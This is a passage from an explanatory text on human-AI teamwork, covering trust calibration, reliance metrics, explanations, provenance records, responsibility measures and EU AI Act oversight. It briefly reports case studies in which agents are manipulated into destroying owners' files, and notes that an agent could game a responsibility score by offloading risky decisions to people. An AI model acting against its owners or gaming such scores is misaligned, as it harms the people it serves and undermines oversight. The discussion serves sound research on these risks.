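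Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust can be right on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose software identifies damaged buildings correctly in 95% of daylight photographs and 60% of smoky ones, and an operator sees equal numbers of each. An operator who always expects it to be right about 78% of the time is correct on average, but trusts it too little in daylight and too much in smoke. Lee and See call this poor resolution. Trust should also be specific to each of the machine's functions, since a drone that flies well may be bad at recognising cracks.

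The corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. As Durán and Pozzi explain, most philosophical accounts treat trust as reliance plus an extra factor, such as goodwill or commitment. The difference between trust and reliance is clearest when something goes wrong. Someone whose friend reveals a secret feels betrayed and can reasonably demand an apology, whereas someone whose car won't start may be annoyed but can't reasonably expect the car to apologise. On this view, people who trust software misunderstand what kind of thing it is, because it has no goodwill and cannot take on an obligation.

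One reply is to drop the extra factor and treat trust as a rational estimate of how likely a machine is to do its job. Critics respond that this only gives reliance another name, since it can't explain why some failures deserve blame and others don't. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also objects, on practical grounds, that talk of trusting AI may make it easier for companies to blame the software for harm they caused. Other philosophers keep the word but say that the trust is really in the people who design the system.

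This last view fits the story of Sarah's assistant Alice, which was good at arranging meetings but favoured its own company's coffee shops. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a common model in which trust depends on a partner's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence applies more sensibly to a company than to a program, but Tielman and colleagues say researchers have rarely studied how trust in an agent depends on trust in its developer.

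The objection matters less for experiments, because they mostly measure reliance, whatever one calls the attitude behind it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with a machine is misleading, since they may have reached the same answer without it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. It uses two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. The person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer:

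- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person held firm.

Suppose an operator and a program each judge whether 100 photographs show damage:

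| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator first right | 58 | 12 |
| Operator first wrong | 22 | 8 |

The operator alone is right on 70 photographs and the program on 80. After seeing the program's answers, the operator switches in 11 of the 22 cases where she should, so her RAIR is 11/22, or 50%. She holds firm in 9 of the 12 cases where she should, so her RSR is 9/12, or 75%. If she leaves her other answers alone, she ends up with 58 + 11 + 9 = 78 right. Here is how she compares with people who follow simpler rules:

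| When the two disagree | RAIR | RSR | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Always follow the program | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| This operator | 50% | 75% | 78 |

Each simpler rule's scores add up to 100%. On yes-or-no questions like these, only a total above 100% shows that someone switches more often when the program is right than when it is wrong. The operator's total is 125%, so she has some ability to tell the difference, though it may come from knowing when she is unsure rather than from spotting the program's mistakes. She would still have done better by copying every answer from the program. With the same RSR, she would have to switch in at least 14 of the 22 cases to beat the program.

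Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used this approach. Another ten used the older approach of judging only the final answers, which counts a person as over-relying if they were wrong from the start and the AI happened to agree with them, even though the advice changed nothing.

RAIR and RSR require people to answer before they see the advice, but in everyday use people often ask a chatbot without first working out an answer. Committing to an answer may make people more critical of the advice, so an experiment could find less over-reliance than occurs outside the laboratory. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not apply to trained operators who use a system every day.

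### Explanations

Designers hoped that explanations would help people tell good AI advice from bad. In early experiments, people who received explained advice did better than people working alone, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people judging whether reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with such an AI would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them notice its mistakes.

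Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. They recruited 1,626 people online, who either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation, such as the words that had most influenced the AI. Each condition had about 100 people. In the review tasks, the researchers paid a bonus that nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

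On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88%. In the other two tasks, the AI's help also improved people's scores, but adding explanations again made no significant difference. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

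Better explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers wrote some by hand, and another version also argued for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the answers the AI was unsure about, but their overall scores did not rise. Still, on the beer reviews, 70% of people who got handwritten explanations of this kind said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

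A later experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), used RAIR and RSR to separate these effects. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to important features, but they lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Both effect sizes are very uncertain (the interval for the drop in RSR runs from 1% to 25%), but their directions suggest that the examples made people easier to persuade in general.

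Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything, which could make overreliance worse. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Sources worked better because they reduced reliance on wrong answers, although they increased reliance on right ones by less than explanations did. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so they were reading the explanations and could act on an obvious flaw.

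*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small benefit from explanations, which improved appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points overall. People followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people agree with it more will tend to raise their scores, as in the early experiments.

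Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues studied this in 2023 with mazes, where a marked route may be much quicker to check than to find. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), their five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. Sources may also have done better in the 2025 experiment because they give people something to check. A drone that outlines a suspected crack on a photograph should therefore be more useful than one that sends a paragraph on why buildings of that age tend to crack.

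### Confidence and wording

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people did well when they saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, but nobody saw the answer without the figure, so the experiment can't show how much the figure contributed. The researchers also had to correct the model's confidence figures before displaying them, because the original figures didn't reliably reflect the model's accuracy. Raees and Papangelis list displays of the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

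Tests with language models have had mixed results too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. The experimenters tried a permanent warning not to rely on the model, highlighting of uncertain words in its advice, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more of the good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor choice about whether to rely on the model.

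A model's choice of words also conveys confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often a model was overconfident by how often people relied on confidently worded answers, which was measured separately. The estimate averaged nearly 10% across languages for OpenAI's GPT-4o and was as high as 40% for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are now old, but the calculation shows that a model can become safer either by making fewer mistakes or by sounding less certain when it makes them.

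### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt a user's habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them, which made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. In their study of 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did.

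*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the forcing functions that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. A tired responder might switch off such a prompt, as pilots do with alarms that won't stop.

Results also vary from task to task. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that such prompts can make people more inclined to follow a machine. People who have to think hard about a question they can't answer may conclude that they need the machine.

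Even so, forcing functions have better evidence behind them than most alternatives. Raees and Papangelis count them, along with second opinions, among the few measures that improved appropriate reliance. A coordinator could use them selectively, for example by asking an operator to judge one photograph in ten before seeing the program's answer. This would irritate operators less and still provide the initial answers needed to calculate RAIR and RSR.

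### After an error

People can lose trust in a machine after a single mistake. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 people, Paul Robinette and colleagues studied how a robot might regain that trust. After guiding someone badly, the robot apologised, promised to do better or gave another reason to follow it. All these methods could restore trust if the robot used them when it next asked the person to follow it, but none worked when used immediately after the mistake. People probably need the reassurance most when they are deciding whether to follow the robot.

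The content of an apology also affects how much trust recovers. In 2021, Esther Kox and colleagues had people play a military video game with an artificial teammate that failed to detect an approaching enemy. Trust recovered significantly only when the teammate expressed regret, and it recovered more when the teammate also explained what had happened.

These results concern trust rather than trustworthiness. If an agent apologises well but still can't detect the enemy, the apology only encourages people to make the same mistake again. The philosophical objection also has some force here, because an expression of regret suggests goodwill that the software may not have. It would be more useful for the agent to say what went wrong, whether the fault still exists and when it is likely to cause trouble again. If people knew that smoke had caused the error, for example, they could keep trusting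 the agent in clear weather.

People sometimes trust a machine too much even after it makes an error. In a 2016 experiment, Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, which pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. They may have assumed that a robot in an emergency must be there for a reason, or suspected that the fire wasn't real. Tielman and colleagues use the term "trust dampening" for deliberately lowering excessive trust, and say that researchers have studied it much less than trust repair.

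### When machines have to trust people

A planning agent also has to decide whether it can rely on people. If two volunteers could check a building, it should ask the one who is more likely to do it. Tielman and colleagues use the term artificial trust for an agent's estimate of how far it can rely on someone. Some researchers object to the term because they think only people can trust. Many people would also dislike having a machine class them as untrustworthy, and an agent may ignore a person who is right. Tielman and colleagues suggest that it may be better for agents to trust people somewhat too much, especially when moral questions are involved.

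Reputation models estimate a member's reliability from past outcomes. In 2002, Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a simple one. Like the software that combines volunteers' labels, it gives newcomers an imaginary record, in this case one success and one failure. After s successes in n tasks, a member's estimated reliability is (s + 1)/(n + 2):

| Volunteer | Tasks completed | Estimated reliability |
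|---|---|---|
| Leo | None assigned yet | 1/2 = 50% |
| Tom | 2 of 2 | 3/4 = 75% |
| Mira | 8 of 10 | 9/12 = 75% |

Tom has a perfect record, but two tasks are too few to rank him above Mira. The model can also give less weight to older outcomes. If Mira's eight successes were yesterday and both failures were today, and yesterday's outcomes count half, she has the equivalent of four successes in six tasks. Her estimate falls to 5/8, or about 63%. This drop might be an early sign that she is tired.

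It is harder to decide what counts as a success than to calculate a trustworthiness score. A volunteer who turns back because the stairs are unsafe has made a good decision, yet the system may record a failure. Tielman and colleagues point out that an agent often can't see what people do, and that speed sometimes matters more than precision. The estimates are also hard to test because nobody has an independent measure of how trustworthy a person is. If the planner stops asking people with low scores, those people get no chance to raise their scores.

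### How trust spreads through a group

When an agent has no experience of someone, it can use what others report. Suppose another team's agent reports that Leo completed all eight tasks it gave him. If the planner accepts this fully, its estimate for Leo rises to 9/10, or 90%. If it is unsure about the other agent and counts each reported outcome as half an outcome, the estimate is 5/6, or about 83%. In 2006, Luke Teacy, Nicholas Jennings and other researchers at Southampton published a model called TRAVOS, which sets such weights by checking how accurate each source's earlier reports were.

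Repeated reports can mislead the planner here, as copied reports of an emergency can. If two agents report the same eight tasks and the planner counts each task twice, Leo's estimate rises to 17/18, or about 94%. To avoid this, the planner needs a record of each report's source.

Members can also exploit the system. A volunteer who has completed one of six tasks has an estimate of 25%, but could double it to 50% by registering under a new name. Starting newcomers at 25% would remove this advantage, but it would be unfair to honest newcomers, and most volunteers in a disaster zone are newcomers.

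People pass on trust in machines to one another. Yaohui Guo, Jessie Yang and Cong Shi modelled this with 15 pairs of people, each of whom searched for targets with two drones. Their model assumes that a person's trust in a drone depends on both their own experience and their partner's, and it predicted people's trust better than a simpler baseline. Thirty people is a small sample, but the result suggests that one operator's bad experience with a drone could affect how colleagues treat it. This helps if the drone is faulty, but if the operator misunderstood the controls, the whole team may neglect a working machine.

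Tielman and colleagues suggest that people might also trust an agent because of the reputation of the technology company behind it, or because they trust the manager who introduces it to the team. In both cases, people may trust the agent before anyone in the team has seen it work.

### Partners that reinforce each other's bias

Calibration is harder still when people and machines learn from each other. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of a security operator who uses a program to spot possible intruders on CCTV. The operator corrects the program according to his views about age, skin colour or clothing. Because he is in charge, the program treats his corrections as the truth. It then flags more people who fit his prejudice, and he takes this as evidence that he was right.

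To see how such a loop could grow, suppose 10% of the people the program flags are intruders, whether or not they wear a hood. The operator is suspicious of hoods and marks 15% of hooded people as intruders, so the program learns that figure. If he starts from the program's 15% and again adds five points for his own suspicion, he will mark 20% in the next set of labels and 25% in the one after that. Testing the program against the operator's labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two agree. RAIR and RSR wouldn't reveal it either unless somebody else had established who the intruders were.

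Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found a similar effect in experiments with 1,401 people, published in late 2024. In one, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. They chose "sad" 53% of the time, slightly too often. A program trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants, who began with almost no bias, then saw the program's answers and chose "sad" 56% of the time. Bias grew significantly less when people learned from other people. Participants were often unaware of how much the program had influenced them. The bias passed from people to software and back only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would grow in a system retrained repeatedly over months.

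Human and machine errors can also combine without retraining. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which lay people used a program to help them choose between diagnoses of a cold, influenza and dengue fever. In one condition, the program had learned from data in which some diseases were much more common than others. This imbalance affected how appropriately people relied on the program and interacted with their tendency to ignore how common each disease is.

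Ramchurn and colleagues suggest independent reviews of users' labels, but warn that these are expensive. They also describe software that detects unreliable labellers and gives them tasks to improve their skills. This works less well when most of the labels are unreliable, and in the CCTV example one operator supplies all the labels. A cheaper check would be to have a second person judge a sample of the footage without seeing the operator's labels or the program's scores. If the reviewer found 20 intruders among 200 hooded people and the operator had marked 40, the discrepancy would be obvious. But a reviewer with the same prejudice as the operator would miss it, so door records or other evidence of who was entitled to be there would be better.

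People should check a program before other systems use its output. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of software that labels some faces as those of potential criminals and passes the results to a system that decides whom the police should monitor. Once the second system has used those results, it may be very difficult to trace a wrong decision back to one operator's dislike of hoods.

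## Tracing decisions and assigning responsibility

An investigator can trace a wrong decision to its source only if somebody recorded what the decision relied on. In the police example, a provenance record could show that the decision to watch someone relied on one operator's corrections.

Organisations can combine their records only if they describe them in the same way. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a common vocabulary. Luc Moreau, one of its two editors, also co-wrote the 2014 article on human-agent collectives.

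### Entities, activities and agents

PROV uses three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a photograph, a plan or a car. An activity, such as a drone flight, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's actions. An agent can be a person, an organisation or software, so "party" is a clearer word here.

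Entities need fixed aspects so that a record can identify a specific version of a thing. W3C gives the example of driving a car from Boston to Cambridge. "Car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" can be two separate entities, and the drive uses the first and generates the second. Similarly, a damage map from nine o'clock and its noon update should be separate entities, so that people can later tell which one a commander saw.

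Seven kinds of link connect the three types:

| Link | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Activity to entity | A planning session to a photograph |
| Was generated by | Entity to activity | The photograph to a drone flight |
| Was informed by | Activity to earlier activity | The planning session to the flight that supplied the photograph |
| Was derived from | Entity to earlier entity | The plan to the photograph |
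| Was attributed to | Entity to party | A report to the resident who wrote it |
| Was associated with | Activity to party | The flight to the drone's software |
| Acted on behalf of | Party to party | The drone's software to its pilot |

The links describe only what has happened. But a plan is an entity, so a record can also include what people intended to do, and an investigator can compare those intentions with what they did.

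### The graph of one decision

Suppose Rosa, a resident, reports that people are trapped in a school. A drone flies there and photographs a collapsed roof. Helen, the commander, uses the report and the photograph to plan a rescue, and Asha, a medic, sets out. The record of this decision is a graph whose arrows point back in time:

1. Asha's trip has an arrow to Asha and another to the plan she followed.
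2. The plan has arrows to Helen's planning session, to the report and to the photograph. The session has an arrow to Helen.
3. The photograph has an arrow to the flight. The flight has an arrow to the drone's software, which has an arrow to the pilot it acted for.
4. The report has an arrow to Rosa. The flight also has an arrow to the report, because the drone used it to decide where to go.

The photograph has no arrow to Rosa's report, even though the drone would not have taken it without the report. W3C warns that an activity may use something that has no effect on what it produces, as when an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. Rosa's report led the drone to the school but did not change what the camera recorded there, so the photograph would still show the collapsed roof even if she had made the story up.

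PROV doesn't specify when one entity counts as derived from another, so designers have to decide. Their choice affects the results when software uses the provenance graph to work out what a false report has affected.

### Warning a team about a withdrawn report

HAC-ER's provenance agent uses such a graph during an operation. When someone withdraws a report, the agent looks for plans that relied on it and warns the teams carrying them out. If Rosa realises that she named the wrong school, the software follows the arrows backwards from her report to Helen's plan and Asha's trip. It then warns Helen and Asha, even though Rosa may not know they exist.

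The warning should prompt Helen to reconsider the trip, which may still be worthwhile. In the earlier example of combining reports, a public report and a responder's confirmation together gave a 0.93 probability of an emergency. The responder's confirmation alone still gives 0.83.

The graph can also show that two reports are copies of a third, so that software doesn't count the same rumour three times. This works for reposts on a website, but not when a resident hears a story from a neighbour and reports it as her own observation.

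Jennings and colleagues suggested in 2014 that software could also learn from the shape of these graphs. A map entry that many volunteers have checked and built on, for example, will have a different pattern of links from one that everybody ignored. Trung Dong Huynh and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 on data from three applications. Using only measurements of the graphs, their programs could judge the quality of crowdsourced data and pick out instructions among the chat messages in an alternate-reality game, with high accuracy. A coordinator could use such a program to decide which reports to check first. It would be less reliable against people who knew how it worked, since saboteurs could approve each other's entries to produce the right pattern.

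### Gaps and clutter in the record

People do much of their work without leaving a record. Suppose a neighbour tells Asha that the school's front stairs are unsafe, and she goes round to the back. The provenance graph shows that she received a plan and arrived late, but not why. It may also show that a message reached her phone, but not whether she read it. Jennings and colleagues propose adding probabilities to provenance records, so that software could treat it as likely, but not certain, that Asha saw a warning before she went in.

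Agents that communicate in writing can leave much fuller records. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation that reconstructed how a large group of OpenAI's agents behaved and collaborated during an evaluation.

Full records soon become too large to read. If 200 people and machines each produce one entry every ten seconds, a 12-hour shift produces 864,000 entries. Reading them at one per second would take ten days without a break. Ramchurn and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the analysis of such graphs breaks down in large systems that produce data every second. Some of the data may also be in companies' private databases, where outsiders cannot follow the links.

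Software can shorten the record by merging entries, for example by replacing hundreds of position readings with a single entry for the flight. But this can hide a reading that showed the drone leaving its route. Ramchurn and colleagues want summaries that people can question and trace back to the original entries, because otherwise the summary adds another layer that nobody understands.

An investigator also needs to know who made the record. PROV can record the provenance of a group of entries, called a bundle, which could reveal that the only account of an agent's mistake came from the company that sells the agent.

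### How much responsibility does each member have?

Even a perfect provenance graph doesn't determine who is responsible. PROV links a party to an activity if the party had any role in it, and W3C's examples include an audience member at a panel discussion. In the drone swarm story, a record would link the lost drones to both Tom's request and David's launch, but it would not show whether Tom should have foreseen the danger.

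One way to assign responsibility is to ask what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) bases a measure on this question. Under the simplest version of the test, a person caused an outcome if it would not have happened without them. By that test, nobody causes the result of an 11–0 vote, because changing any single vote would not change the result.

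Chockler and Halpern therefore find the smallest number of other changes that would make a member's choice decisive. If this number is k, the member's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k). A member who did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before one person's vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

Suppose two people and a software agent vote on whether to send a crew into a damaged building. If all three vote to send it, each member's vote would be decisive only if one other member switched. So k is 1, and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the vote is 2 to 1, either member of the majority could have reversed the decision alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The member in the minority has a degree of 0.

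The two majority members' degrees add up to 2, so these degrees are not shares of a total. They also depend on what other people were ready to do. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Billy has a degree of 0, but Suzy's is only 1/2 because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Likewise, an operator who approves a reckless flight would have a degree of only 1/2 if a colleague had been about to approve it too, though many people would not accept the colleague's readiness as an excuse.

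*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes a different criticism, that the measure ignores how many ways a member could have changed the outcome. Suppose a mission goes ahead unless the commander and at least one of two advisers object, and nobody objects. Each of the three needed one other person to object, so each has a degree of 1/2. Yet the commander could have stopped the mission with either adviser, while the advisers could not have stopped it without her.

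The paper's alternative uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the members of a group. One lists every order in which the three might have objected and counts how often each member's objection would have been the one that stopped the mission. There are six orders. The commander's objection is the deciding one in four of them, and each adviser's is in one:

| Case | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley share |
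|---|---|---|
| 3–0 vote | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| 2–1 vote | Majority 1 each; minority 0 | Majority 1/2 each; minority 0 |
| Mission that nobody stopped | 1/2 each | Commander 2/3; advisers 1/6 each |

The Shapley shares always add up to 1, which is useful for dividing responsibility within one incident. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is easier to compare between incidents.

### Knowledge and blame

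Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, taking into account what people knew. They imagine ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner when only one rifle has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The calculation can also use what somebody should have known. This matters for a doctor who never read a drug's warnings, and for an operator who ignored a warning on her screen.

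Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. It isn't a moral judgement, however, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, both of which matter morally. The result also depends on which choices the analyst includes. An analyst who counts the three votes but not the engineer's decision to give software a vote excludes the engineer from responsibility.

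Later work also accounts for chance and for what agents are able to do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers two driverless cars approaching a junction in snow, and uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility, taking into account what each could do. It also studies agents that weigh the responsibility they might incur against the reward they expect. This could make an agent more careful, but a designer would have to make sure it couldn't improve its score just by handing every risky decision to a person.

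### Responsibility in mixed teams

A team can also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. In *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022) compare this to planning a picnic where Alice is responsible for transport and Bob for food. If Alice is a driverless car, somebody first has to check that it can make the journey.

One concern is responsibility gaps, in which a group is responsible for a failure but it is unclear which of its members are. Chockler and Halpern's measures show how a gap can arise. Suppose two volunteers could each have checked a basement. Each was 90% sure that the other would do it, and neither did. Either could have prevented the failure, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. But each thought there was a 10% chance that her own decision would matter, so her degree of blame is 0.1.

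Yazdanpanah and colleagues still recommend that members share some responsibilities, because a team has no backup for a job that only one member can do. They accept that sharing makes the team somewhat less efficient, and stress that members have to coordinate. In the basement example, a coordinator could name one volunteer to do the check and the other to confirm it.

Accountability is harder to assign when control shifts between people and agents. If an agent can see more of the situation than the person can, it may be reasonable for the agent to lead temporarily, but someone still has to answer for what happens then. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that people should stay in control of important decisions, and therefore responsible for them. Yazdanpanah and colleagues reply that people don't always know which part of a system they are supposed to take over, or when.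 They want a team to be able to determine at every moment who would be accountable for a failure. Their paper sets out a research agenda for this rather than testing a finished method.

Wang and Liu suggest recording who has the authority to accept the remaining risk. The number of approvals can be misleading. If five people sign off a software change but one manager can overrule them all, the final responsibility lies with the manager. A safety officer has independent authority if nobody can overrule her refusal. In a rescue, a structural engineer might have this authority over entering buildings, while the commander accepts the other risks.

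Such arrangements assume that an agent knows whose instructions it is following. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents case studies in which software agents could be led to act against their owners' interests, for example by destroying files. Those who might be responsible include the agent that carried out the request and the developers who gave it unrestricted access to the computer. The paper argues that today's agents cannot reliably verify who people are and lack a clear model of whose interests they should serve. A provenance record might therefore list an agent as acting on its owner's behalf even though the request came from a stranger.

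### When the nearest person takes the blame

When responsibility is unclear, it may fall on whoever was closest to the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of "the nearest human operator".

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to MIT Technology Review, headlines blamed Uber at first but within days focused on the distracted safety driver. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the responsibility because she had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to prevent complacency.

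Provenance records can make this problem worse. A log that starts on the morning of an accident will include the operator's last click, but not the decision, made months earlier, to give her two seconds to respond. PROV can cover such decisions, because software has its own provenance, including its supplier and version history. An investigator could then follow the graph from the operator's click back to whoever set the time limit.

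Requiring a person to approve each decision does not solve the problem if that person lacks the time or information to refuse. If a coordinator has three seconds to check each assignment, as in the earlier example of 100 pairs of responders, her approval is weak evidence that she was responsible for a bad one.

### Testing a team before use

It is better to find such weaknesses before the system is in use. Software testers usually know the right answer for each test case, or can list every state the program might be in. Neither is realistic for a mixed team. Ten members, each in one of five conditions, have almost ten million possible combined states, even without counting where they are or what they know. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that the software may change its behaviour as it learns, and that tired or overloaded people make mistakes that no model predicts precisely.

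Developers tend to test the machine by itself or with assumed human responses. A drone might pass every test that assumes the operator answers within ten seconds, then fail in use because a real operator takes a minute.

Trials with real people take a long time. If a team completes 300 missions without a serious failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such missions, or 1,500 hours if each mission is a half-hour game like AtomicOrchid. A software update could then make those results out of date.

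Simulations can run thousands of missions overnight. Ramchurn and colleagues also suggest using digital twins, simulations that mirror a particular real system. A designer could ask what would happen if a third of responders refused their tasks or if messages arrived five minutes late. The software would then identify which dependencies caused the failures and what might prevent them.

Such a simulation can be useful even if nobody knows exactly how people will behave. If the team stays safe whether 5% or 40% of responders refuse, the designer doesn't need the precise figure. But the simulation cannot reveal a problem that its designers left out, such as responders who accept a task on their phones and then do something else, so field trials are still needed to find out what to simulate. Ramchurn and colleagues report no experiment testing their proposal, and they warn that the experts needed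 to certify such systems may be too expensive for small companies.

### Logging and oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, so a planner like HAC-ER's would probably be classed as high-risk if a fire service used it.

The act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Suppliers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The act does not require a full provenance graph, and an automatic log of the software would not record the neighbour's advice to Asha.

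Suppliers must also design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They should also know that people tend to rely on it too much. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This gives an operator some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, because an employer that never gave her the authority to stop the system would have failed in its own duty.

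None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in the act, including emergency dispatch, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

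The AI Act also doesn't set rules on who pays for harm. A separate EU directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

### Consent that continues

A log of Asha's movements could show that she reached the school as fast as she could, but also where she stopped to rest and whom she met.

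Jennings and colleagues argue for continuing consent because people often don't know what data they give off or what others infer from it. A volunteer who accepts terms in the morning may expect the system to use her location to find jobs near her. By the afternoon, the system may be using the same data to estimate how tired she is, and a month later an investigator may use the data to decide whether she was negligent. She could not have meaningfully agreed to these uses if nobody had thought of them yet.

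Their argument draws on medical ethics, where Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill criticised the idea of consent as a kind of contract. It also draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which the setting determines whether sharing information is appropriate. Asha may be happy for her team to know where she is, because they could rescue her, but not for her employer or insurer to know.

Under continuing consent, a volunteer who has to approve every use of her data will soon approve everything without reading it. A system could instead request approval only before using the data for a new purpose or sharing it with someone new. Even these requests would be a nuisance during a rescue, so some would have to wait until the end of the shift, as would the new use or sharing.

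Provenance could make a refusal effective. Under EU data-protection law, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, though withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. If Asha withdraws her consent, software can follow the links from her location data to everything derived from it, as it does for a withdrawn report. But deleting all of it might destroy the evidence of why another responder was hurt. A compromise is to replace her name with a code that only an independent investigator can match to her, although her route from home to the school might identify her anyway.

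## What happens when AI agents join working teams

A team can do badly even if every part of it works. The drones may fly well and the planner may choose sensible pairs, but that is little help if the commander is too busy answering questions to read the plan. Tests of single decisions or components miss such problems, so researchers also have to study whole teams.

### HAC-ER as a complete system

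The emergency responders who assessed HAC-ER could tell its designers whether they had misunderstood the job, but their approval doesn't show whether a crew would rescue more people with the system than without it. Testing that would require comparable crews to run the same exercise, some with the system and some without it.

Some of the methods behind HAC-ER were used in real disasters. After the Nepal earthquake of April 2015, volunteers on Zooniverse labelled satellite images, and researchers at Oxford combined the labels into maps for Rescue Global, the charity that had helped design HAC-ER. Zooniverse volunteers did similar work after the Caribbean hurricanes of 2017. No emergency service appears to have adopted the full prototype.

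### Working alone or in pairs at Procter & Gamble

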